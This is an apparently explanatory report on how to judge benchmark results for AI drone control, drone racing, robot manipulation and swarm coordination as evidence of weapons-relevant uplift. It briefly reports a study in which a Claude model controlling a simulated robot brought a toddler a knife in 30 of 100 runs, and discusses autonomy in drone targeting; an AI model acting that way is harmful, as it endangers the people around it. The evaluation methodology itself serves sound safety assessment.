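The models were also too slow to control a legged robot's joints in real time, which would take about 83 decisions a second. They made one every few seconds. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation of these robots while the model produced each decision, to find out what a much faster model could do. This is a fair way to estimate what future models could do, but a real robot could fall while waiting for a decision, so the scores overstate what the same models could do on a real machine today.

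Some of the July results are also already out of date. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra specifying gripper positions itself, without a specialised controller. The model briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark of robot control, ahead of models built for the purpose. It still pauses for seconds at a time before moving, and one roboticist Williams interviewed called it "not very useful" at present. The pauses matter more for a drone, which will lose a moving target, than for a robot arm, which can still finish many jobs slowly.

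### Reaching a target without noticing

DroneCATS, a benchmark from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, measures how well models control a drone step by step. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each model a camera image and an instruction such as "go to the white car". The model could fly towards a point in the image, turn, stop to think, or declare that it had arrived. An attempt succeeded only if the model declared arrival with the drone close to the target and the target in view.

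The researchers recorded separately how often the drone got close enough, whether or not the model declared it. A selection of the ten models shows how far the two measures can differ:

| Model | Reached the target | Succeeded | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.5% | 64.4% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 55.0% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.2% | 46.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.1% | 21.2% | 1.4 |
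| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 26.2% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, after further training | 32.5% | 31.2% | 0.6 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reached the target more often than Claude Opus 5 but succeeded less than half as often, because it frequently failed to declare arrival. The first version of *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reported that small open models often reached the target more reliably than the leading models. The revised results only partly support this, because Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5 both reached the target more often than any small model.

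Which column matters depends on whether the user is supervising the model. A user who gives an order and walks away needs the model to recognise when it has finished. For a user who watches the video and can judge that themselves, the relevant figure for Qwen3.5-9B is closer to 63 percent than 21. The scoring is also lenient in one respect, because a false declaration of arrival does not cancel a later correct one. A model that constantly declared arrival could therefore score well even though its declarations would be useless to an absent user.

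The last two rows show how a score of zero can mislead. Cosmos3-Edge-2B never succeeded as released. After further training on examples of drone actions, it succeeded in 31 percent of attempts, even though it reached the target only about six percentage points more often than before. The model could already fly to some targets, and the training mainly taught it to declare that it had arrived. Anyone with the skill can train an open model further, so an evaluator who tests only the released version may report no ability when a modest amount of training would produce it. The evaluator should then estimate how many people in each actor class could do that training.

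### From the simulator to a real machine

Park and colleagues also flew a small commercial drone in 100 real attempts across five models and four kinds of task. The correlation between simulated and real success across the 20 combinations was 0.57. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated and real results ranked the combinations in the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The researchers conclude that DroneCATS can replace real flights. It is probably good enough for deciding which models to fly, but it doesn't seem to be an adequate replacement for anyone who needs an actual success rate.

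The problem is clearest with moving targets. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in about half of its attempts at them in the simulator but failed in all ten real flights, because the video and command links added a delay to each of its slow decisions. The further-trained Cosmos model, which decides much faster, succeeded in five out of ten. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

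Across all the real flights, the small trained model succeeded 11 times out of 20 and Gemini 9 times, so the claim that the small model outperforms the leading ones is weak except when the target moves. The real flights also had a shorter time limit and a stricter definition of "close" than the simulated ones, so the percentages are hard to compare.

Even the moving targets in the DroneCATS simulator were slow, travelling at 0.3 metres per second outdoors, about a fifth of walking pace, and half that speed indoors. The drones in Project Pilot also flew slowly, in one office with a limited number of people, and Andon did not test them outdoors or in crowds. Ten runs in the same office measure how consistently a model performs there, but give little evidence of how it would perform in other offices. Anthropic itself says that judging operational capability would require more varied and realistic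 experiments. None of these tests involved bad weather, jamming or anyone trying to avoid the drone, so the same software would probably perform worse in the field than its scores suggest.

Real buildings also contain surprises that a simulator's designer may leave out. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk a four-legged robot around a loop of office corridors, and every model failed, whatever aids it had. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the door until someone stopped it. Such incidents don't provide a success rate, but they help evaluators decide what to include in the next simulator.

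### Scaffolding, refusals and a moving baseline

The software and tools around a model, often called its scaffolding, can change a score as much as a new model can. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with the organisers' standard setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 99.9 percent, at lower cost, with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps.

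Sparse scaffolding understates what a skilled user could get from a model, while elaborate scaffolding overstates what a beginner could get. An evaluator could run the test twice, once with the ordinary product a beginner would use and once with the best setup a well-funded team could build. The first score would go into the estimate for lone individuals and the second into the estimate for states. If the evaluator can run only one test, the better setup is the safer choice for a warning, because others will copy good scaffolding once someone publishes it.

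Refusals should be reported separately. Suppose a model declines 40 percent of requests and succeeds in 75 percent of the others. Its overall score is 45 percent, which on its own would lead a reader to underestimate the model's ability. If a company hosts the model, 45 percent is the success rate a user gets while the safeguards work. If the model is open, the company can't enforce the safeguards, so 75 percent is the better guide. A high score on a harmless proxy task shows ability but can overstate how much help a malicious user would receive, because a model may help someone inspect a bridge but refuse a request that mentions a weapon.

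Drone-Bench uses a human-AI baseline because Anthropic wanted to know when models working alone would match a competent team, the point at which it expects pressure to reduce human oversight. The comparison does not measure uplift. A model that passes could give a group with no programmers something like the work of Andon's team. That may be a very large gain, but nobody measured what such a group could do without the model. A laboratory that already employs people like Andon's would mainly save time.

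This baseline will also change, because the team built its software with the coding agents available at the time. If it repeated the work with GPT-6 Astra, the new software would probably be better, and Fable 5's 47 percent on mapping would fall even though Fable 5 had not changed. Keeping the old baseline alongside an updated one would again address this. Adding a group of beginners would supply the missing p₀ needed for an uplift estimate.

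Without a baseline, even an impressive result is weak evidence of uplift. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) describes a drone control station for which an AI model wrote all the code, with minimal human input. Burke, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, demonstrated it on a real drone in flight. But free programs for commanding drones already existed, and the study had no comparison group trying to build or install one without AI.

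## Judging navigation and manipulation results

Roboticists usually publish to show that a new method beats earlier ones. An evaluator assessing weapons relevance wants to know what a particular group could now do that it could not do before. Papers rarely include a direct answer, but they often contain much of the information needed to work it out.

### Six questions to ask

An evaluator can work through a paper or benchmark in this order:

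1. What did the researchers measure? A lap time, a success rate and a place in a ranking are different quantities, and only the success rate can go straight into an uplift estimate.
2. What were the conditions? The machine may have known the course or practised in the same room, and probably nobody was trying to stop it.
3. What computer and sensors did it use? A method that depends on tracking cameras around the room, or on a link to a data centre, is less useful outside a laboratory than one that runs on board.
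4. How often did it fail, and in how many attempts? Records and videos usually show the best run.
5. What did the researchers release: a description, working code or a trained model?
6. Whose bottleneck does the advance affect?

### Drone racing from Swift to Abu Dhabi

Drone racers steer small drones through a course of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. Autonomous racing is a popular test of flight software because it requires fast vision, positioning and control at once. Early progress was slow. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), the top speed in a series of academic contests rose from 0.6 metres per second at the first contest in 2016 to 2.5 metres per second by 2019.

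In 2022, Swift, a drone-racing system from the University of Zurich, became the first to beat champion pilots head to head. *Nature* published the work in 2023. Swift reached about 22 metres per second on an indoor track, using a two-lens camera to judge depth. Its designers had trained part of the software with a motion-capture system, which records a drone's exact position from outside. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, says the race took place in a controlled laboratory setting.

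In April 2025, MonoRace, a drone system from Delft University of Technology, won an independently organised competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera and a motion sensor, and banned any external help with positioning. MonoRace flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds and reached about 100 kilometres per hour. It also eliminated three human world champions in a row.

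MonoRace's win was less decisive than it sounds, because none of the three champions recorded a finishing time against it, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. Two other autonomous drones lost their quarter-finals to human pilots and also recorded no finishing time.

The Delft team had trained several controllers that traded speed against safety. The one that won the individual time trial completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable one completed 38 of 43, but its best time was about 23 seconds, slower than at least three of the five times that human pilots recorded in the knockout rounds. The time trial counted only a team's fastest run within 15 minutes, so crashes had little effect on the result. Someone who needs a drone to arrive on the first attempt would choose the most reliable controller, even though it is slower.

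Both of the winning controller's crashes happened because violent manoeuvres overloaded a motion sensor. With a correction for this, it completed all three flights, but three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The team's simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it did not accurately model the drone's errors in judging its position by camera. An evaluator could therefore use such a simulator to estimate speed but not p₁.

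Fast Company Middle East reports that a human pilot named Kim won the 2026 contest, beating team TII Racing's drone by five races to four after the drone struck a gate in the last race. Four wins out of nine are compatible with a true win rate of about 14 to 79 percent, so the drone may have been better or worse than Kim. Delft's 2025 drone could not detect other drones and had flown into one, but Delft won the main multi-drone race in 2026.

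An organiser quoted in City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* credits software for almost all of the improvement between the two seasons. He was promoting his own event, but the 2025 results also suggest that software matters a great deal. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team that reached the podium that year. Its top speed in the time trial was 43.2 kilometres per hour, less than half of Delft's.

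To estimate uplift, the evaluator should compare an autonomous drone with the pilots an actor already has. It hardly matters whether the drone can beat a champion pilot, because few actors have one. A slow but dependable autonomous drone might add nothing for an army with hundreds of trained pilots but a great deal for a group with none.

### Known courses and unfamiliar places

MonoRace had a map of the gates, so it did not have to explore. It knew their size and shape and used them as landmarks to work out its position. Bahnam and colleagues point out that MonoRace's vision software relies heavily on the gates being rectangular, while people adapt to a new gate shape without training. The race was indoors, without wind or rain, and there was enough light for human pilots to fly by camera. Experts were there to tune the system. After a crash or repair, they flew a cautious lap and used its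 images to correct the camera settings. Without the map, the light or the experts, the drone would probably fail more often, but we can't estimate how much more from the race.

The race does show that a drone can fly fast over a short course without satellite positioning. MonoRace also completed the course when a badly placed cable corrupted half of its camera images. On a flight with three-quarters of them corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. This is useful evidence about how the drone copes with faulty equipment, but weak evidence about how it would cope with deliberate deception.

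Another competition, the AI Grand Prix founded by Anduril, made the course less predictable. Semafor reports that entrants submit software for a standard drone. Brejlová writes in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that the drones had one camera and no satellite positioning, and that nobody knew exactly where the gates would be in the Californian semi-final. One team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team finished ninth by having its drone find a gate, fly through it carefully and only then look for the next. Even so, only two of the team's four drones survived.

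The entrants' backgrounds indicate that small teams can write such software without a defence company's engineers. One member of the Czech team was 16 years old. A group of Georgia Tech students and alumni placed seventh in the virtual qualifying rounds, which drew about 3,000 teams, according to *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026). But only 15 teams reached the semi-final, where they received drones that already flew, so the contest does not provide a typical success rate. It also provides no baseline, because it did not test what the same people could have done with older tools.

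To fly through clutter such as trees or furniture, a drone must avoid obstacles whose positions it does not know beforehand. Specialised software has done this for years. In 2021, researchers in Zurich used only onboard sensors and computing to fly drones through forests at speed.

General AI models did worse at navigation in the tests by Berman and colleagues. In one set of 11 simulated tasks, including mazes and walls with gaps of different widths, a model steered a four-legged robot while a ready-made controller moved the legs. The best model scored 54 out of 100. The models mainly had trouble keeping track of where the robot was. In another case, the model steering a real robot detected a small bin but classed it as out of the way, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

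One of these tasks shows why testing on a familiar course is a problem. The models had to plan a whole route from a map before the robot moved. On a simple L-shaped course, every model improved after a few practice runs. On a harder course, neither of the two models tested completed any trial, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a specific sequence of movements and were not yet general planners. A benchmark that scores machines on the course where they practised can't distinguish a learned sequence from general planning ability.

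### Why cheap computing matters more than the record

The neural network that sent commands to MonoRace's motors had three layers of 64 artificial neurons, with on the order of 10,000 learned numbers, compared with billions in a large language model. It ran 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, a small processor of a kind that racing drones already carry. The vision software needed a more powerful onboard computer, which added to the cost of the complete system. Bahnam and colleagues think networks like this could bring near-optimal control to "even the smallest and cheapest robots". They acknowledge that such fast flight has military uses, for defence as well as attack, but hope and expect that most applications will be civilian.

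Cheaper computing matters more than taking a second off a racing lap because it lets an actor buy more machines. Suppose an inspection drone costs $800, including $500 for its computer, and a new method works equally well on a $50 computer. The drone now costs $350, so the same budget buys about 2.3 times as many. The number of successful inspections could rise by the same factor, even though the success rate per flight has not changed.

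An evaluator could track this trend, which lap records don't capture, by recording each year the cheapest computer that can fly a fixed, harmless course at a given success rate.

*MonoRace* includes the training settings for the competition controllers. An experienced team could use these to build similar ones, but a beginner would struggle to use them. The paper helps mainly with control and with navigation on a mapped course, so an actor whose drones can already fly but cannot recognise the right object would gain little.

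### Robot arms and vision-language-action models

To train a vision-language-action model, researchers typically record people steering a robot through many tasks and pair each recording with a written instruction. The model learns to predict the next short movement from the instruction and the latest camera images. The robot makes that movement, takes new images and repeats until it finishes the task or fails.

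Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues write in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026) that these models can cope with unfamiliar settings and transfer skills from one robot to another. Such transfer is still unreliable. The vision-language-action model in Berman and colleagues' kitchen tests failed at the three new tasks, even though their scenes came from the same benchmark as those of the standard tasks.

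The field has no single agreed test. In RoboArena, people in several university laboratories compare pairs of control systems on real robot arms without knowing which system is which. BEHAVIOR sets long chores in simulated homes, where a robot must move around as well as handle objects. Because RoboArena mainly produces a ranking and BEHAVIOR measures how much of a chore the robot completes, their scores are not interchangeable.

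Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark that specifically tests transfer to unfamiliar places. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It then does the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A score from these new scenes is better evidence of a general skill than one from the practice room, though success in simulation may still not carry over to a real humanoid.

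### Reading the 2026 scores

General-purpose language models now get the best results at manipulation. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index that ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every system built specifically for robots. Playground has also tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. In November 2026, the best system completed 43 percent of the tasks in these benchmarks at least four times out of five, up from 25 percent three months earlier. In the year before those three months, the share rose only from 17 to 25 percent.

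Absolute performance on difficult tasks is still low. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the top language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in AI fees, most of which goes to failed attempts. At that success rate, these figures imply about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

Playground projects that the success rate would reach about 90% within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, and about 25% at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster projection rests on very little data, since two models released eight days apart account for roughly three-quarters of the three-month gain on the index's scale. Playground also offers robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject. The recent jump is real but may not continue at the same rate.

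The index is also easy to misread. Playground gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, the leading robot model in October 2024, on the same benchmark, but this does not mean it is 100 times as likely to complete a task. If two systems each make 200 attempts, one with a true success rate of 62 percent has about the same odds of outscoring one with a rate of 50 percent, although the relative uplift is only 1.24. A rating shows which system is better, but estimating uplift requires the success rates.

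Judging how well a model controls a robot requires watching it do so, because written tests can miss failures. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in text but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so such mistakes would be rarer in ordinary use.

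The top language models are also hard to use in the field because they normally run in the developer's data centres, so the robot needs a connection. MonoRace's software, by contrast, ran entirely on the drone.

### What robots can do at a competitive cost

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) presents an index of how well existing robots can perform tasks from American jobs. Robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, which account for 34 percent of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

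The "limited settings" qualifier matters as much as the three-quarters figure. In *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, the Korean journalist 최 (2026) explains that the index distinguishes between places designed for robots (such as assembly lines), fairly orderly places (such as warehouses) and unpredictable ones (such as roads). A robot that can do a task only on an assembly line still counts as able to do it. Automating the surrounding work can also be expensive. Robots can weld, but automating the whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as human labour.

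Better manipulation could help ground robots do the supply, bomb-clearing and repair work that armies already want from them, and it could also let factories make more weapons with fewer workers. The index gives some reason to expect progress in factories first, since their owners can arrange them to suit robots. Repair looks further off, because today's robots can do little general repair work even in highly controlled environments.

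Unlike a business, an army might pay five times the price of human labour to keep a soldier away from a bomb, so the 0.3 percent is not an upper limit on military use. For a small group with idle members and no wages to pay, people may have an even larger cost advantage over robots than they do in American industry.

No published study appears to show that poor robot manipulation currently holds any actor back. People can assemble small drones by hand. If assembly labour makes up 10 percent of a machine's cost, removing it entirely would let the same budget buy only 11 percent more machines. Better manipulation would matter more to a state that had parts and money but could not find enough workers. Manipulation scores alone can't reveal such a shortage, but production records could, for example if they showed parts piling up while assembly jobs stayed vacant.

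### From 60 to 90 percent

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a drone can fly across a cluttered warehouse to a marked shelf, and a new navigation program raises the success rate from 60 to 90 percent. Failures fall from 40 to 10 in every 100 flights, a fourfold reduction. The success rate rises by a factor of 1.5, or by 30 percentage points. All three descriptions are correct, but a press release would probably use the fourfold reduction.

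An evaluator who wants to know the uplift for hobbyists has more to find out. In this invented case, each new fact replaces or adjusts the figures in the row above:

| What the evaluator learns | Without the program | With the program | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark result | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Another free program already scores 80% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Both programs do worse in unfamiliar buildings | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
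| Only a quarter of hobbyists can install the new program, and the rest use the older one | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Hobbyists complete the rest of the job only half the time | 25% | 26% | 1 point |

The 30-point benchmark gain becomes an uplift of one percentage point. Professional engineers could all install the program and might rarely fail at the rest of the job, so their uplift would be nearly the full eight points.

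The benchmark can also understate the gain. If a job requires five successful crossings in a row, and the crossings are independent, the same change in the success rate of a single crossing raises the chance of completing the job from 8 to 59 percent, a relative uplift of about 7.6.

The number of test flights also matters. If each program made only 20 flights, and one succeeded on 12 and the other on 18, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain would run from roughly 3 to 52 points. The evaluator should carry that whole range through the later rows of the table.

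A higher success rate may also change who uses the program. Someone who can't afford to lose two in five drones might ignore a program that works 60 percent of the time but adopt one that works 90 percent of the time. Their gain would then depend on what they were doing before, such as flying the drone by hand or not attempting the job.

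## Judging swarm-coordination results

Better coordination mostly changes how many machines one person can manage, and has less effect on whether each machine does its job. Success per flight, a common measure in navigation research, can therefore miss most of the uplift. An evaluator also has to check that a reported swarm really is one, because people use the word for very different things.

### Three arrangements with one name

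Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian military news site, lists "swarm" among the most overused words of the war and separates three arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the drones get their tasks | If one drone drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Many drones at once | Each has its own pilot or fixed route | Its task stays undone |
| Central plan | A person or program plans for the whole group | Its task stays undone unless the planner reassigns it |
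| Swarm | The drones share information and divide the work among themselves | The others can take over its task |

Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones belong in the first row. Hundreds may fly at once, but they generally follow assigned routes, and according to Militarnyi, there is no known public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. Drone light shows, which can involve thousands of machines, follow a central plan.

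The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) also describes a central plan, this time for cargo flights at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The operator then flies each drone by hand for the last few minutes.

All three arrangements can look alike from the ground, because drones following a good timetable arrive together even if they never exchange a message. Experts also define a swarm differently. Militarnyi's definition has no minimum size, so three cooperating drones qualify. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, suggested that a full swarm could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting by themselves. It probably also matters to people selling or funding the software that "swarm" sounds more impressive than "timetable".

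Demonstrations can be hard to classify too. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, describes one operator directing five drones against an old tank on a farm in Maryland. Auterion's drones took off in formation and covered the last 200 metres by themselves. But the operator had chosen a separate aim point for each drone, so the demonstration was closer to terminal guidance for five drones at once than to a group dividing up its own work. An evaluator can learn more by removing one drone mid-flight and seeing whether the others take over its task.

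The distinction between a swarm and a large number of drones matters for uplift because launching many drones at once requires no advance in coordination. In June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian air bases with 117 drones that did not act as a swarm. New coordination software should therefore be compared with the same number of drones flown by separate pilots or following a fixed plan. Comparing a swarm of 20 with a single drone would credit the software with the effect of 19 extra drones.

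### What one operator can manage

The number of drones a crew can use at once is the number of operators times the number each can supervise, up to the number available. Suppose ten operators inspect power lines after a storm, and each flight succeeds 60 percent of the time.

| Situation | Drones in use | Successful inspections per round | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator flies one drone | 10 | 6 | – |
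| Each can supervise five, and 50 drones are available | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Each can supervise five, but only 20 drones are available | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Each can supervise five, but only 10 drones are available | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Success per attempt is 60 percent in every row, so a test that measured only that would show no uplift. With 20 drones, the number of drones limits how many inspections the crew can complete, so software that let each operator supervise 50 would not increase the total further. With ten drones, the crew completes no extra inspections, but two operators can now do the work of ten. Whether this counts as uplift depends on whether the other eight have something useful to do.

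Success per attempt can even fall while the number of completed inspections rises. If operators who watch five drones pay less attention to each, and the success rate falls to 40 percent, 50 drones still complete 20 inspections, more than three times as many as before. But failures rise from 4 to 30 per round. If every failure destroys a drone, the crew loses drones 7.5 times as fast, which only a well-supplied crew could sustain.

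An operator's attention also limits how many drones they can use at once. If a flight takes 20 minutes and needs the operator's full attention for the last four, one operator can keep at most five drones in use, and only if they arrive one after another. Software that cut those four minutes to two would raise the limit to ten. Better terminal guidance could therefore increase the number of drones per operator without any advance in coordination.

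The same software will help some actor classes much more than others. A lone individual with one drone gains nothing from it. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and faces an enemy with far more people, so operators may well be its bottleneck. The United States makes about 50,000 a year, according to InternetUA's *Українська технологія для запуску роїв дронів зацікавила Пентагон* (2026), summarising a Forbes article. Brett Velicovich, head of the American drone maker Powerus, told reporters that the country has plenty of operators now but could run short if production grows a lot. His company is working with a swarm-software firm, so he has an interest in saying this, but the production figures support his claim. If he is right, swarm software offers the US military a small gain in numbers today and a larger one if production grows.

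Coordination hardware and software also make each drone more expensive. If they raise the price by 25%, the same budget buys 20% fewer drones, and the estimate should subtract that loss from the gain due to coordination.

### Losses, links and larger numbers

A figure for drones per operator should come with a description of the test that produced it. The evaluator should count everyone the mission requires, including planners and navigators, and record how long the crew sustained that ratio. Supervising 20 drones for five minutes in an empty field is much easier than supervising them through a night shift.

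The evaluator should also measure what happens when the group loses members. Suppose 20 drones search a field and the evaluator grounds five just after take-off. The remaining 15 would cover 75 percent of the field on fixed routes. If a coordinated group covers 90 percent, coordination adds 15 percentage points of coverage. If it covers only 60 percent, perhaps because the others wait for messages from the missing five, the group is more fragile than one flying fixed routes.

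A swarm may keep working when it loses contact with its operator but fail when its members lose contact with each other, so the two kinds of lost link need separate tests. Public accounts of swarms in combat do not appear to include measurements of either.

Communication becomes harder as the group grows. A group of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 drones form 3 pairs, 25 form 300 and 100 form 4,950. If every drone exchanges messages with every other, the network can quickly run out of capacity. If each drone exchanges messages with only four neighbours, 100 drones need 200 links, but information takes longer to reach the whole group. An evaluator should therefore record how much data each drone sends at several group sizes.

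*Computing on the Fly* (2026) reports on a workshop where 47 experts discussed civilian drones. Butler, Stewart and colleagues warn in it that large fleets will compete for limited radio spectrum, and that planning paths so drones avoid one another becomes far more complex as their numbers rise. Methods that work in simulation may also leave real vehicles switching back and forth between choices or stuck waiting for each other. The report calls for a first demonstration with 1,000 drones by 2028, so success with ten drones today is weak evidence that a method would work with 1,000.

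A plot of results against group size would show where adding drones stops helping much. If 10 drones search 70 hectares in an hour and 20 search 80, the second 10 add only 10 more hectares, and an actor might do better to use them elsewhere.

### What research groups have shown

In *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022), Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. The drones used only onboard sensors and computers, and shared their planned paths to avoid collisions. This was a real swarm, and it showed that small machines could coordinate among obstacles without outside positioning. The paper's main contribution was to group navigation, so it doesn't estimate how much work a swarm could save an operator.

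OFFSET, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021, focused more directly on swarm size. It aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. Raytheon, one of the contractors, reported that a single operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones in the final exercise. That figure comes from a prepared site and is a poor guide to swarm sizes in war, since the Ukrainian officer whose account appears below typically uses three drones.

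More recent studies test whether general AI models can do parts of swarm coordination. *AirCopBench* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on more than 14,600 questions about images from several drones. Many of the images were degraded. The questions covered the contents of the scene, image quality and what the group of drones should do. The best model trailed people by about 24 percent on average, and its results varied between tasks.

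That gap shows a weakness in combining several views, but it doesn't measure how well a group of drones would fly. A model that answers poorly could still be useful if each drone needed only its own camera. A model could also answer well but be too slow to act. *AirCopBench* appeared in March 2026, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

DroneCATS, the drone-control benchmark described earlier, also tests fleets. Park and colleagues gave each model four simulated drones and had it control them in two ways. In one, the model saw all four cameras and chose every movement itself. In the other, it acted as a commander, writing an order for each drone, while four copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 did the flying. Each figure in this selection comes from 30 attempts:

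| Model | Success when flying all four drones | Success as commander |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 87% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3% | 50% |

Delegation helped the large models partly by saving time. When one model had to choose all four movements, the fleet moved about eight times a minute, compared with 29 times under a commander. Smaller models often gave every drone the same movement, even though each drone had a different view.

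Park and colleagues conclude that the command structure matters more than the model. The table overstates the effect of structure, though, because most models also got a better pilot when they became commanders. Qwen3.5-2B rose from 3 to 50 percent, but it can barely fly a drone, so much of that gain must come from having Gemini Robotics-ER 2 as the pilot. The fairest comparison is Gemini Robotics-ER 2 commanding copies of itself, which raised its success rate from 53 to 77 percent. That gain is large, but with 30 attempts in each setup, it could be partly luck.

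The scoring also makes some results look more cooperative than they were. An attempt succeeded if any of the four drones declared arrival at the right place. In the easiest task, finding a car by its number plate, each pilot could check a car alone, and nearly every commander succeeded at least 70 percent of the time. The hardest task required the fleet to read three numbers, add them and send a drone down the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts, and their orders contained the correct sum in every successful attempt. Other commanders often reached the right corridor by chance, and the scoring counted those arrivals as successes too.

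These fleets follow a central plan by Militarnyi's distinction, since the pilots take orders from the commander and don't consult each other. The commander also needs steady images from every drone, which could be hard to maintain under jamming. Park and colleagues did not test lost links or vary the size of the simulated fleet.

The tests on real machines used only two drones, because the radio links of more than two interfered with each other. The interference came from using an inexpensive consumer drone, so it isn't a general limit, but it's a good example of a bottleneck that better AI would not remove. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six attempts at the hardest task, Claude Opus 5 in three and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in one. Five out of six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 36 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

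### Swarmer in Ukraine

The best-documented swarm software in combat comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company with American investors. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2025, called its use the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. The available figures come from people in different positions:

| Figure | Who gave it |
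|---|---|
| Usually 3 drones, and up to 8 in other units | A Ukrainian officer who uses the software |
| More than 100 uses by one unit | The same officer |
| Tests with up to 25 drones | Swarmer's chief executive |
| More than 100,000 combat missions supported since April 2024 | Authors who develop the software |

The officer is a customer and not neutral, but he has less reason than the company to exaggerate the size of the groups. He said a three-drone mission takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) and would take nine without the software. By his figures, the software cuts the number of people per drone from three to one. If the same three people could run eight drones, the reduction would be eightfold, but he did not say how many people the larger groups need.

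His comparison covers only labour. Nobody has published success rates for similar missions with and without the software, so it is unclear whether the threefold saving comes with better, worse or unchanged results. He also described a period when the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network.

Fink and Westlake (2026) give the figure of 100,000 missions in *NATO Drones*. They argue that NATO should adopt coordinated autonomy quickly, and they acknowledge that they develop such systems. The "supported" missions may include flights in which the software helped a single drone, so the total can't be used as a count of swarm attacks.

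Company accounts offer a rough check on how widely swarm software is used. According to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026), Swarmer's revenue was $329,410 in 2024 and $309,920 in 2025, nearly all of it from one customer. If the software were spreading quickly through an army, one would expect sales to grow. But a company may give its product away in wartime to gain experience and publicity, so low revenue doesn't prove low use.

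Repetition can make a company's claim look like independent evidence. In the Journal's report, Swarmer's chief executive says, "You set the target and the drones do the rest." *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a summary of that report, attributes almost the same words to the officer. Someone who read only the summary would think the company's sales claim came from a soldier.

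Accounts of the human role also differ. According to the Journal, an operator tells the drones to search an area and engage when they find an enemy position, and the drones decide which of them strikes and when. Fink and Westlake describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision, and Swarmer likewise says that a human decides whether to pull the trigger. The system is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition if a person approves a particular target after the drones find it, but it looks much more like an autonomous weapon if the last human decision comes before the drones have found anything. An evaluator should record when the last human decision happens, because "human in control" can describe both cases.

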